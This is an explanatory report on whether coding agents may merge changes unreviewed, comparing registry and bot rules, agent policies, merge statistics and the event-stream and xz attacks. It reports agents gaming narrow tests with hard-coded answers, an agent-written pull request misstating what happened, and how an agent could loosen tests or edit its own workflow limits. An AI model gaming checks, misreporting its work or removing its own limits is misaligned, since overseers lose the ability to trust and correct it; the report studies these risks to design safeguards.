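In March 2026 TomWikiAssist, an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude, wrote several Wikipedia articles without bot approval, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated, and an editor blocked the account. Wikipedia's rules on bot-like editing mostly covered speed and volume, but this agent worked at a human pace. It also published the name of its supposed operator, and editors could not tell whether the name was correct or who was responsible for revealing it.

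Stopping the agent was harder than stopping an approved bot. An editor halted it by posting a string of text known to stop agents built on Claude, but the string failed when another editor tried it about a week later, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code. The block on the agent's account held because Wikipedia controls its own accounts. A software project that gives an agent a merge right should likewise be able to withdraw it without the agent or its operator cooperating.

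Wikipedia tightened its guideline on AI writing the same month. "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day," said Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the change, in Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*.

### What the rules share

| Project | Who may open the change | What it may contain | Checks | Wait | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
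| Julia, new package | Registrator, for the author | A new registry entry | Name, licence, dependency limits; the package installs and loads | 3 days | Anyone, by commenting |
| Julia, new version | Registrator, for the author | The next version of a listed package | As above, with the version number in place of the name | 15 minutes | Anyone, by commenting |
| Nixpkgs | Committers, r-ryantm or the project's automation; others with a committer's approval | Packages in one directory | No tests among the bot's conditions | Until someone who maintains all the packages asks | Those maintainers, by not asking |
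| Conan Center (2022) | Contributors approved by hand | Version changes only | Builds and a signed legal agreement | None | No separate step for objections |
| conda-forge | The project's bot | New versions, migrations or both | The feedstock's automated checks | No set wait | The package's maintainers, by changing a setting |
| English Wikipedia | A bot with approval for the task | Edits that belong to the task | A supervised trial beforehand | None for each edit | Administrators, by blocking it; often others, with a stop button |

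All of these projects allow only narrow kinds of changes. The package collections also require each change to meet a condition that a program can check, such as altering only version numbers. Wikipedia often can't check edits this way, so it has people watch a sample of them first.

A named person, such as the package's author or maintainer or the bot's operator, usually answers for the result. This may be the easiest condition for a coding agent to meet, since a project could require a particular maintainer to agree to clean up after the agent before it merges anything. But that would help little if one person had to answer for hundreds of merges a day.

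Finally, somebody can usually stop the change or the bot. Conan Center gave people the least chance to do this because it merged labelled changes immediately. That was tolerable only if the label was almost never wrong.

### What reverting leaves behind

A project that accepts a few bad merges because it can revert them may still leave users with broken software. A revert is a new change that restores the old text. This works well on Wikipedia because the next reader sees the corrected page, but installed copies of software stay broken until the project publishes a fixed version and each user installs it. Someone who has locked their dependencies will stay on the bad version until they update the lock.

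Replacing the code also doesn't undo what it did while it was running. Anyone who stole passwords still has them, and the new version won't restore deleted files or correct a year of appointments saved an hour late unless someone writes a repair for that specific damage.

In package collections, users may install a new version very soon after it is merged. Merging a pull request to Julia's registry makes the new version available. On conda-forge, a version can reach the public before the merge. When a maintainer pushes a version update to a branch of the feedstock itself, the system publishes the resulting packages straight away, so conda-forge asks maintainers to work in their own forks. A limit on merging alone would not prevent such a release, and closing the pull request afterwards would not recall the packages.

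Repairs can cause new problems. Julia's registry lets people tighten the dependency limits of old versions after publication, so that later installations avoid combinations that don't work. In the *Announcement* thread, a user pointed out that a project whose settings had worked before might then fail to install.

The harm from a bad merge therefore depends on how soon a release follows. The developers of a library released monthly may have weeks to catch a mistake, although the code will already have run on their own machines. A project that wanted to let an agent merge could guarantee itself time to catch mistakes by keeping unattended changes out of releases for a week or two. This would help only if somebody used or examined the main branch during that time.

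### Sorting an agent's changes

If a project lets an agent merge only some kinds of change, it needs a rule for identifying them from the diff. The agent's description isn't enough, because a pull request titled "fix typo" can contain anything.

Formatting changes are the easiest kind to recognise. Many projects use a formatter, a program that arranges spaces and line breaks in a standard way. The rule can accept a pull request only if running the formatter on the old code produces exactly the new code. The check must use a fixed version of the formatter with settings that the agent can't edit. The project then doesn't need to trust the agent, but the agent also isn't much use, since the project could have run the formatter itself. Wikipedia discourages purely cosmetic edits, even harmless ones, because they clutter the history and waste reviewers' time.

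Documentation is harder, because a rule can easily confirm that a pull request touches only files in a documentation folder, but not that the new text is true. Wrong instructions can lead a reader to delete data or switch off a security setting. Rules based on file location can also allow files they weren't meant to cover. The nixpkgs bot's check for packages in the permitted directory used to pass when someone changed the directory's README, which isn't a package, until Walther's *ci/github-script/merge* corrected it. No harm came of this, because the README had no package maintainer who could ask for the merge. In other projects, some text files contain instructions that coding agents follow, so a rule that allowed all text files could let an agent rewrite its own instructions.

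Changes to code comments are a slightly better candidate for unattended merging. A program can strip the comments from the old and new versions and check that the remaining code is the same. The rule would have to exclude comments that other tools read as commands, such as those that switch off a warning. It still wouldn't ensure that the comments were accurate.

Tests usually have their own folder too, so a rule can identify them by location. But tests also help determine whether other changes may merge, so an agent that can loosen a test can make its next change pass. A project could allow agents to add tests but not to alter or remove existing ones. Even then, a new test may record the wrong behaviour as correct, and later developers may preserve the mistake because fixing it would make the test fail. Test folders can also hold more than tests. The attacker who compromised xz, a widely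 used compression tool, hid harmful material in test files.

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. Computer scientists have proved that no program can always tell whether two pieces of code behave identically. Some refactorings are mechanical enough to handle like formatting. For example, if the agent says it has renamed a function everywhere, a trusted tool can do the same renaming and compare the results. For larger reorganisations, the project has to rely on its tests.

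Bug fixes have no characteristic form. They can be one line or a thousand, in any file, and whether a change is a fix depends on what the software was supposed to do. A rule can require a new test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code, which proves that the change had some effect on the tested case. Passing the existing checks proves less. Paul Norman, a contributor to the OpenStreetMap website, considered being stricter about low-effort AI pull requests that failed the automated checks, but found that most AI pull requests passed them, as Norman (2026) explained in *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*

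Build scripts turn source code into the program that people install. They run on developers' computers and sometimes users', often with internet access, and a short edit to one can change everything the project produces. A rule can recognise the usual build scripts by name, which is useful mainly to block unattended changes to them. However, a build can also call on other files almost anywhere in the repository.

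The same is true of workflow files, which are easier to find because GitHub requires them to be in one folder. They often run the tests and may contain the auto-merge rule, so an agent that could merge changes to them could remove its own limits. conda-forge's ban on custom workflows is a sensible precedent.

Restricting file paths works much better for keeping an agent away from certain files than for showing that its change is harmless. A project can reliably block edits to workflow files, named build scripts and the list of dependencies, and GitHub offers path limits on what its AI reviewer may approve. But once the agent may edit ordinary source code, the path doesn't show whether an edit is a bug fix, a new feature or a mistake.

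### The parser fix again

A rule could confirm that the calendar library's 60-line fix for truncated files edits only the parser and its tests, adds no dependencies, passes every existing test, and includes a new test that fails without the fix.

The project could go further and collect several thousand real calendar files. The rule would run the old and new parsers on all of them and block the merge if any file that used to load now gave different events. The reviewer would then no longer have to wonder whether the fix had broken the parsing of those files.

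The library's maintainers would still have to decide how the parser should handle a file that breaks off partway. They could do so before the agent started, by writing a few sample files and the result they wanted for each. A human would then have made the important decision, and the agent would have a much narrower requirement to meet. But the samples would cover only the breaks the maintainers had thought of, and results on ordinary files are little evidence of how the parser would handle a file designed to attack it.

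None of the rules at Julia, Conan Center or conda-forge would let this fix merge into the library unattended, because they all depend on a form that the fix doesn't have. A human would have to read it, which for a single fix would also be quicker than building the collection and writing the samples. Those extra checks would be worth the effort only if agents changed the parser often.

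## How projects and companies admit coding agents today

GitHub has rules specifically for its own coding agent, Copilot. A developer can give Copilot a task, and it writes the change unsupervised and opens a pull request. GitHub treats Copilot "like an outside contributor in an open source project", even in a private repository whose owner pays for the agent.

### GitHub's rules for Copilot

The automated checks on Copilot's pull request don't run until a person allows them, which guards against harm that a change could do before anyone merges it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises that person to read the change first, watching especially for edits in the folder that holds the workflow files.

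The hold on automated checks also slows the work down. An agent can often fix a failing test once it has the result, but a person has to return after each attempt and press the button to run the checks. In March 2026 GitHub added a setting that lets a repository's administrators skip this step and have the checks run immediately. GitHub presented the setting as a way to iterate faster "despite the risks", and left the hold on by default.

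GitHub's other rule is that if a project requires approvals, one from the person who asked Copilot for the change doesn't count, so somebody else has to approve it. Authors already can't approve their own pull requests, but without this rule a developer could have Copilot write the code and then approve it as if a colleague had written it. The rule has no effect in projects that require no approvals, which is common when there is only one maintainer. Where administrators let the AI reviewer's approvals count, the other approver may be another program.

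Neither rule covers an agent that runs on a developer's own computer and uses the developer's account. Some agents work this way and leave no public sign of their involvement, according to Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), a set of statistics on what agents do in public repositories. GitHub attributes the change to the developer and applies the developer's permissions. The cautious treatment therefore applies only to agents with their own identity, and a developer who finds it inconvenient can switch to an agent that doesn't have one.

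### What open-source projects accept

SQLite, a small database engine that runs inside most phones and web browsers, has one of the strictest policies on coding agents. In May 2026 its developers published an instruction file for these agents that says "SQLite does not accept agentic code", as reported by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools. The sentence originally included the word "currently", but the developers soon removed it to make the statement stronger.

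SQLite's ban on agent code has a limited effect because the project rarely accepts outside code from people either. A contributor needs prior agreement, legal paperwork that places the code in the public domain, or both. Otherwise, the developers will read a short, well-written pull request as a demonstration and then rewrite the change themselves. Similarly, an agent may report a bug if the report includes a test case that reproduces it, and may attach a patch to illustrate a possible fix. Under this policy, the agent in the earlier calendar library example could submit a truncated file that crashes the parser and even its 60 lines of code, but a maintainer would write the code that was merged.

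Accepting only bug reports from agents still burdens maintainers. SQLite's forum received so many AI-generated bug reports, of varying quality, that the project moved them to a separate forum. Its lead developer, D. Richard Hipp, was making many code changes to resolve issues raised there, so at least some of the reports were useful. Armin Ronacher, whom Willison quotes on reports about the agent framework Pi, complains that AI rewording hides the real problem under confident and often wrong guesses about its cause. He wants people to send only the command they ran, what they expected, what happened and the exact error.

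LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, lets contributors use AI to write code but bans "agents that take action in our digital spaces without human approval", according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). An agent that opened pull requests by itself would break that rule even if it didn't merge them. LLVM also asks contributors to label AI-assisted changes, which it says "is intended to facilitate reviews". Reviewers can use the labels to decide which changes to check more closely, but the project depends on contributors to add them, and those who haven't read their agent's code may be the least likely to do so.

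One argument for such limits is that someone has to maintain the code after it is merged. Willison quotes the programmer James Shore, who calculates that if a team doubles its output and each piece of code costs twice as much to maintain, its maintenance costs quadruple. Even if each piece costs the same as before, the total doubles. A company team usually maintains the code it adds, but an open-source contributor may get the feature they wanted and leave the maintainers responsible for it for years.

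Mario Zechner, who created Pi, makes a different argument, which Willison endorses: people make mistakes, but they write slowly, which limits how many mistakes can enter a project in a day. Agents remove that limit, and if nobody is following their work, small errors can pile up until the code is very hard to repair. This argument counts against unattended merging even if an agent makes fewer mistakes per line than a person, provided it writes enough lines.

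*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* reviews 44 documents that take a position on the future of pull requests. Twelve propose restricting who may submit them, and 11 propose replacing them with another unit of work. Most of the rest propose keeping them and adding tools or records around them, and only one proposes eliminating both pull requests and human review. The sample includes only people who published an opinion, so it can't show how most projects behave.

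Two of the documents propose that outsiders send a "prompt request", an instruction for an agent, and let the project run it. One suggests that supporters could also lend the project computing credit to pay for this. The maintainers could then choose the agent and would know its exact instructions. They would still need to judge the resulting code and decide whether they wanted the change.

### How often agents' changes merge without a reviewer

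Many projects have no written policy on agents, so what they do in practice has to serve as their policy. Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026) found no human reviewer for 44.3% of 230 agent pull requests that projects merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026. In a second sample of 268, from 16 July to 14 August, the share was 54.5%. Both samples come from public repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks).

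A rise of ten percentage points is somewhat more than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. But it isn't good evidence that people were reviewing less, because the figure rose for some agents and fell for others.

| Agent | Merged changes with a human reviewer, May to June | July to August |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 79.5% |
| Cursor | 87.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 44.4% |
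| Devin | 41.7% | 32% |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 32% |

The later figures also include ZCode, an agent whose merged changes had a human reviewer only 13.3% of the time. Amplifying looked at no more than 120 pull requests per agent, however many the agent had opened, so adding an agent whose work people rarely review can noticeably shift the total. Amplifying calls the later page a preview and warns that its numbers may change.

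The definition of a reviewer matters more than the sample size. Amplifying counts a change as reviewed only if a non-bot GitHub account other than the author's reviewed it. Suppose the calendar library's maintainer runs Claude Code on a laptop, reads the 60 lines there, asks for two corrections, then opens the pull request from their own account and merges it. Amplifying would count this change as having no human reviewer, although the only person responsible for the library had read all of it. A maintainer who merged the change without reading it would leave the same record.

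Amplifying concludes that an agent is merging its own work if most of its changes merge and few have a human reviewer. That conclusion is too strong for agents that work through a developer's account, because the developer may well have merged the change. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the same account submitted and merged 77.51% of merged pull requests written by agents, compared with 57.63% of those written by people. Merging one's own work was thus already common before agents, and a fair comparison would measure agents against that practice rather than against review of every change by a colleague.

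How an agent is built also affects how much evidence of correction its users leave. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent pull requests by hand and found neither a round of feedback nor any reviewer-added code in 79.1% of them. It found one or the other in 29 of Copilot's 49 pull requests, but in only one of Codex's 167. Copilot's users probably aren't that much more careful. They correct Copilot by commenting on its pull request or adding code to it, where everyone can see. If a developer corrects an agent before the pull request exists, the pull request doesn't show the correction.

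Many of the recorded reviews come from other AI systems. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares pull requests by agents and by people in the same repositories. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had some kind of review, a slightly higher share than for people's. But AI agents were the only reviewers in 58% of those cases, so a person had reviewed only about 30% of all the agents' pull requests. About a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent rather than review in the usual sense. As the paper notes, though, maintainers may inspect a change without leaving a comment.

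The largest of these studies, *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026), covers an earlier period. It analysed 25,264 pull requests by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code from May to July 2025, across 2,361 repositories with at least 100 stars, and sorted them by how many people reviewed the change and how many added code to it. A single developer did both in 78.9% of cases, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*. The share rises to nearly nine in ten when it includes cases where one person reviewed the agent's code without changing it.

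All five patterns that Raida and Hou used include at least one reviewer, so their results can't show how often projects merge without review. They are better evidence that a second person is rarely involved. Even small teams that handled more than 30 agent pull requests in the three months mostly relied on one reviewer. Projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests that one person handled and 80.3% of those that several people did. These similar rates don't establish that extra reviewers change little, because one person most often handled new features while several people most often handled fixes, and the merge rate doesn't measure whether reviewers improved the code.

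Agents were still a novelty for most of these projects. The median repository had one or two agent pull requests in three months, and in 42% of repositories fewer than 5% of contributors were involved in any. A maintainer who sees so few has little reason to write a merge rule for them. Projects tend to auto-merge either all agents' changes or none, and more mature repositories lean towards none.

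### The bot account at PRQL

The PRQL project, which develops an open-source language for querying databases, removed its auto-merge rule because of an agent. Its workflow had turned on auto-merge for pull requests from certain bot accounts, including Dependabot's and the project's own, prql-bot. In mid-March 2026, the project's bot turned on auto-merge for a routine Dependabot update of the tokio package from version 1.49.0 to 1.50.0, and the update merged the next day.

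On 28 March prql-bot opened a pull request, *remove leading blank lines from compileall snapshots* (2026). Someone had asked for the change during earlier work. The description is labelled "Generated with Claude Code", and the commit (a saved set of edits) credits Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author, so a coding agent wrote it. The agent changed some of the project's test files and how the project generates them. The workflow turned on auto-merge at 21:12 because the pull request came from prql-bot and contained a single commit.

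A maintainer then asked the bot to investigate and to open a pull request removing the rule. Claude Code also generated the description of that pull request, *remove automerge job from pull-request-target*, which wrongly states that the blank-lines change "was auto-merged by this job before a maintainer could review it". GitHub's timeline shows that the agent's change came close to merging by rule, but that the maintainer turned auto-merge off at 21:18 and merged it by hand, at about the time the last required checks finished. The preceding six minutes would have been enough to read such a small change, though nobody else can tell whether the maintainer did.

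Removing some blank lines from test files was unlikely to hurt anyone, but the rule was weak because it relied on the account's name and the number of commits. For Dependabot, the name is a reasonable guide to a change's contents, because Dependabot proposes little besides version updates. Once an agent that can write anything is using prql-bot, the account's name doesn't indicate what the next change will contain. Before connecting an agent to an existing bot account, a project should look for every rule that mentions the account.

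PRQL removed the job for all the accounts, so Dependabot lost its automatic merges as well. By May, Dependabot had proposed a new version of a package that PRQL uses to handle SQL, and PRQL's code needed changes to work with it. On that pull request, a maintainer told prql-bot to write the changes itself instead of only reviewing. In a review of such changes, the bot declined to approve its own work and left the decision to the automated checks or a human. The version update had become work for a coding agent, and a rule that checked only who opened the pull request would have missed that.

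### Agents inside companies

Stripe, which processes online payments, gives its agents a great deal of freedom until they finish. According to Stripe's *Minions*, an engineer starts an agent, usually with a chat message, and needn't deal with it again until the code is ready. The agent works on an isolated machine that can't reach the internet, customers' data or the live payment system. Stripe runs the relevant tests from its collection of over three million, and if any fail, the agent gets one more attempt.

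The engineer who started the agent then looks at the result and, if it seems good, opens a pull request and asks another engineer to review it. So two people have normally looked at a change before it merges, which matches GitHub's rule for Copilot in projects that require approval. When Stripe published its second article on the subject, it was merging over 1,300 pull requests a week that contained no human-written code. The isolated machines serve the same purpose as GitHub's hold on checks without making anyone wait, so Stripe's engineers can focus on the finished change.

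The software company Ona no longer requires a human to review every change. Since 13 March 2026, its bot has approved changes that it classes as low-risk. Stark, who described the system for Ona, says the median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to under five minutes. A human still clicks the merge button and can stop the change, but no longer has to read it first, so the click may be little more than a formality.

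AI developers rely heavily on agents but still describe people as involved. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. An automated reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge, while engineers direct and review the work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research and development "but humans remain involved". But a person can be involved without reading the final code, for instance by carefully steering the agent that writes it.

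Several companies say they merge changes with no human reviewer. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a repository at Vercel, a web-hosting company, that holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages, customer dashboards and internal tools. The repository receives over 400 pull requests a week. A person used to approve every one, but an agent now reviews and merges 58% of them. The average time to merge has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds also warn that merging agent-written code can be dangerous.

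At Intercom, which makes customer-service software, agents drive over 93% of the pull requests in the two main codebases, but only a little over 19% get automatic approval with no human reviewer, according to the company's *AI is approving our pull requests*. People presumably still approve most of the rest. The company argues that speed makes software safer, because small, frequent changes are easier to understand and undo than large ones. This is a fair point about size, but it assumes that somebody notices when a change goes wrong.

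OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a team at the company whose members "may review pull requests, but aren't required to". On that team, the coding agent, Codex, reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and keeps revising until they are all satisfied. McCarthy's *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026) reports that the AI team at StrongDM, which makes security software, made it a rule that "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

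StrongDM's team soon found that ordinary tests couldn't replace human reviewers. Its agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returned the answer a narrow test checked for. The team now writes scenarios describing what users should be able to do, often keeps them outside the codebase, and has an AI system judge how many runs would satisfy a user. It also built working imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour.

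These accounts are first-hand, and most come from companies that sell AI products or tools for building them, which gives them a commercial reason to show that the approach works. A company would also be less likely to write about an unreviewed agent that had taken down its website. The accounts are good evidence that established businesses now merge unreviewed changes into software that customers use, but much weaker evidence of how often those changes cause problems.

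### Why a public project is different

A company knows who can propose changes to its private code. It hired them, can ask why they started an agent on a task, and can revoke their access. A public project gets pull requests from strangers, and if it lets certain changes merge without a human, anyone who wants to get a bad change through can see the rule.

Mistakes in much of the software these companies describe are also easier to undo than mistakes in a library. At Intercom, a merged change is running on the company's own systems after 12 minutes on average. The company has staff whose job is to notice if the change breaks something, and its engineers can then restore the previous version for everyone. Library maintainers can't recall installed copies, and they may be asleep, on holiday or at their paid jobs when the first complaint arrives.

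Whatever replaces the reviewer also costs money. Stripe had built its tests and isolated machines for human engineers long before it used agents. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI computing still has room for improvement. Few volunteers could afford that, and the same money would pay the maintainer of a small calendar library to review a great many 60-line fixes.

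Even when a company has accountable staff, it may be unclear who is accountable for a particular change. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that StrongDM's approach "inverts how we assign responsibility for software behavior" and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. When a reviewer approves a faulty change, the company can find out what that person knew and why they accepted it. If nobody wrote or read the code, the company can only ask the people who set the agents' goals and chose the tests. A security company's customers bear much of the risk of working this way, and they have no more say in the decision than a library's users would.

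## What event-stream and xz show about earned trust

Public projects usually give volunteers more authority after they have done useful work for a while. In 2018 an attacker gained control of event-stream, a JavaScript package, by offering to help with it. Between 2021 and 2024 an attacker did much the same at xz, but far more slowly. Both times a maintainer gave access to someone who seemed helpful, and no dependency bot or auto-merge rule played a part.

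A project could promote a coding agent in the same way, by reviewing its contributions until its record looks good enough and then letting it merge code on its own. Event-stream and xz show that a contributor can earn authority through good conduct and then use it to add malicious code.

### A package its author had stopped using

Dominic Tarr wrote event-stream about seven years before the attack, to help programs handle data piece by piece. He soon preferred a newer package he had written, and later replaced that one too. But a popular build tool had adopted event-stream, and by 2018 event-stream had about two million downloads a week. Tarr had published 422 packages on npm. In Changelog's *The insider perspective on the event-stream compromise*, a podcast interview, he described how he maintained event-stream as "basically ignoring it".

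In late summer 2018, someone using the account name right9ctrl emailed Tarr, said event-stream had been useful to them and offered to spend a few hours a week on it. Nobody had offered before, and Tarr accepted at once. He gave right9ctrl permission to change the repository and full publishing rights on npm. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) dates the approach to between 5 August and 4 September.

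The harmless work came after Tarr had handed over these rights. Right9ctrl updated some dependencies, improved the examples and instructions, and released version 3.3.5. Event-stream is therefore only loosely a case of earned trust, since Tarr gave the rights to the first person who asked for them.

But the handful of harmless changes did help turn shared control of event-stream's releases into sole control. A few weeks after the handover, Tarr was giving up about 340 old packages that he no longer used. Where a package already had another active publisher, he removed himself from it on npm. Event-stream seemed to be well looked after, so he gave up his access to that too.

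On 9 September right9ctrl released event-stream 3.3.6, which added a small outside package, flatmap-stream, as a dependency. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) gives only this date. According to Arvanitis and colleagues, the malicious version of flatmap-stream appeared on 5 October. Projects that automatically accepted compatible versions could then receive it.

The attacker wanted to steal from users of Copay, BitPay's Bitcoin wallet. The code looked for accounts with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and tried to steal the private keys that control them. Copay's developers first said that no version they had released contained the code, then confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 did. BitPay fixed the wallet in version 5.2.0. Tarr said in the interview that the attack failed completely and mostly wasted people's time, but Arvanitis and colleagues write that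 it succeeded and directly affected several users.

The download figures make the attack look broader than it was. The Hacker News (2018) reported nearly 8 million downloads of version 3.3.6 since 9 September, but the malicious code didn't appear until almost four weeks after that date. *The event-stream vulnerability*, from the cloud software industry foundation CNCF, roughly estimates over 12 million downloads. That is about eight weeks of the package's entire traffic, so it probably includes many downloads of unaffected versions. Automated builds also download the same package repeatedly, and the malicious code did nothing on machines that weren't building the wallet.

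The first clue came on 29 October, when a developer who wasn't looking for an attack reported that nodemon, a programming tool that relied on event-stream, had begun to warn about an outdated function. On 20 November another developer, Ayrton Sparling, suspected malicious code and asked on event-stream's page why right9ctrl had access. Tarr could no longer withdraw the bad version. According to npm, its security team heard about the problem on 26 November, removed the malicious versions and took over the package. Tarr thinks that if he had kept his access, he would have dealt with the problem when Sparling wrote, and the story would never have made the news.

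### Two years of useful work on xz

Lasse Collin designed the xz file format with others between 2005 and 2008 and was still maintaining the software in 2021. Contributors could send him proposed changes, called patches, through a mailing list. These patches served the same purpose as pull requests.

On 29 October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the list a small, harmless patch. More followed, and they seem fine even in retrospect, according to the software engineer Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). In April 2022 a person calling themselves Jigar Kumar began to complain that one of Jia Tan's patches was taking too long. Jia Tan had sent it three days earlier, and Collin had already merged four others.

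Kumar and another newcomer, Dennis Ens, kept pressing Collin until late June. When Kumar wrote that the maintainer had lost interest, Collin replied on 8 June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Six days later Kumar told Collin he was choking his own project. Ens wrote that he was sorry about Collin's health, then suggested he hand over part of the work. The next day Kumar asked Jia Tan, "Why can't you commit this yourself?"

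Schneier notes in *XZ Utils Backdoor* that these people had never appeared on the list before. Many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and Cox thinks the people were probably invented to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. It's hard to know how much difference they made. Collin wrote as early as 19 May that he had too little time and that Jia Tan, who had been helping him privately, might take a bigger role. By 29 June he was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

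Jia Tan gained permissions over the next year, joining the project's GitHub organisation in October 2022 and merging changes directly by 30 December. For the March 2023 release, Jia Tan signed the version tag, but Collin built and signed the files that people downloaded, according to Collin's own review, published by Tukaani, the xz project. This corrects Cox, who counts that release as Jia Tan's first. Jia Tan then built five releases, all clean. Persson reports on a Fedora mailing list that the Linux distribution began to use Jia Tan's signing key on 4 May 2023, so Jia Tan could publish releases by then.

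After the attack, Collin reviewed each of Jia Tan's changes and marked most of them "OK". Some had needed cleanup, and others had introduced bugs. He still thinks one set of additions was useless, and says he accepted it only because Jia Tan kept insisting. Someone who studied this record at the end of 2023 would have seen an energetic contributor with ordinary faults.

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan merged files containing most of a backdoor into xz. Version 5.6.0 came out the next day and 5.6.1 on 9 March. The backdoor affected remote login on some Linux systems and would have let the attacker run commands on them without a password. Jia Tan urged the Linux distributions Fedora and Ubuntu to adopt the new versions, and an otherwise unknown person who had supplied an earlier patch urged Debian to do the same. On 20 March Collin, who apparently knew nothing of this, asked the Linux kernel developers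 to list Jia Tan beside him as a maintainer of their xz code.

Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that logins on a pre-release version of Debian were using a lot of processing power. A failed login that used to take 0.3 seconds now took 0.8, and a tool that checks how programs use memory was reporting errors. Freund (2024) published his findings on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, adding that he was not a security researcher. Few people had the affected versions yet, since distributions had mostly put them in pre-release systems.

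Collin could recover the project because he had kept some access to himself. According to Tukaani (2024), only he could access the project's main website and a second copy of its repositories, while Jia Tan could reach only what was on GitHub. GitHub suspended both their accounts and restored Collin's on 2 April. He published clean releases on 29 May, two months after Freund's warning. Tarr had kept no such access to event-stream's releases, so npm had to take over the package.

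### Permissions and safeguards

The dates let readers check which safeguards had anything to detect at each stage. In the table, "merge" and "publish" mean that the attacker could do so without another person's agreement.

| Project and date | Attacker's permissions | What happened | What could have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, by early September 2018 | Merge and publish | Harmless changes | Nothing, as there was no harm to find |
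| event-stream, 9 September 2018 | Merge and publish | A new dependency, released in 3.3.6 | A second person, by asking why the package needed it |
| event-stream, 5 October 2018 | Merge and publish, with Tarr giving up his npm access around this time | A malicious version of the dependency | Comparing the dependency's package with its source; a wait of more than six weeks |
| xz, October 2021 to late 2022 | Propose only | Useful patches | Collin reviewed them, and they seem harmless |
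| xz, by 30 December 2022 | Merge | Mostly sound changes | Nothing clearly harmful before 2024 |
| xz, by 4 May 2023 | Merge and publish | Five clean releases | Nothing; Collin compared one with his own build |
| xz, 23 February 2024 | Merge and publish | Harmful material among the test files | A second person, by asking how the files were made |
| xz, 24 February 2024 | Merge and publish | The backdoor, released in 5.6.0 | Comparing the release with the repository; outside testing; a wait of about five weeks |

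A second reviewer would have had a modest chance of catching the event-stream attack. If Arvanitis and colleagues have the dates right, a reviewer on 9 September would have found no malicious code in the new dependency, because it hadn't been added yet. The reviewer could have asked why a package that had barely changed in five years suddenly needed a dependency from an unknown author. But the dependency supplied a feature that a user had asked about in 2015. Tarr had welcomed the idea then, so he would probably have said yes again.

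A reviewer at xz would have had more to examine, because the harmful files were in the repository from the start. A reader's comment on LWN, a Linux news site, lists questions the reviewer could have asked, such as where the files came from and whether someone else could regenerate them. It adds that overworked maintainers struggle to do this sort of vetting. Nobody had to vet the files, because Jia Tan, as co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval, according to The Intercept (2024).

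Collin did handle at least one of the sabotaged changes, though. On 28 February, a patch with a tiny typo stopped xz from turning on one of its own security features, and the project's history lists Collin as the committer. Cox thinks he probably missed the typo, and Collin has since said he found no sign that anyone forged his name on commits. One slip isn't much evidence about review in general, but Collin knew this code better than anyone and had no reason to suspect the author. A reviewer who trusts the author probably won't do much to stop deliberate sabotage.

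Ordinary tests would almost certainly have missed the event-stream code, because it stayed inactive outside its target. Arvanitis and colleagues think that automated analysis would probably have missed it too, whether or not the code was running. Testing did work on xz, where errors began to appear on Red Hat's Linux systems on 4 March, nine days after the release. Jia Tan responded four days later with a supposed fix, which Cox calls "a misdirection, but an effective one". A year earlier, Jia Tan had also arranged to receive the xz reports from Google's automated bug-finding service.

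People trusted the attacker to explain the warning. The same weakness could appear in a project where a coding agent merges changes and also investigates the failures that follow. This could happen without malice if the agent mistook its own error for a harmless quirk of the tests and the maintainers accepted its explanation.

A delay of three days to two weeks, which is common for dependency bots, would not have helped in either case. Sparling raised the alarm 46 days after the malicious version of flatmap-stream appeared, and Freund 34 days after xz 5.6.0. Most xz users were protected because Linux distributions take much longer to move new software from their pre-release systems to everyone else. People like Freund were running the software during that time, which matters more than the number of days.

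Comparing the published files with the repository is the safeguard that best fits both attacks, but it's harder than it sounds. The event-stream repository openly listed the new dependency, so a check of event-stream alone would probably have found no mismatch, because the mismatch was in the dependency. Tarr suggested a tool that would rebuild every package a project uses and check that the results are identical to what npm supplies. He also recognized that an attacker who expected this check could have left the code in the repository, where perhaps nobody would have read it.

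Freund reported that one part of the xz backdoor was only in the release files. Jia Tan signed those files with their own valid key, so checking the signature would not have exposed the backdoor. Releases also legitimately contain many generated files that aren't in the repository, so one more would not have looked odd. A useful check therefore means rebuilding the release from the repository and explaining every difference.

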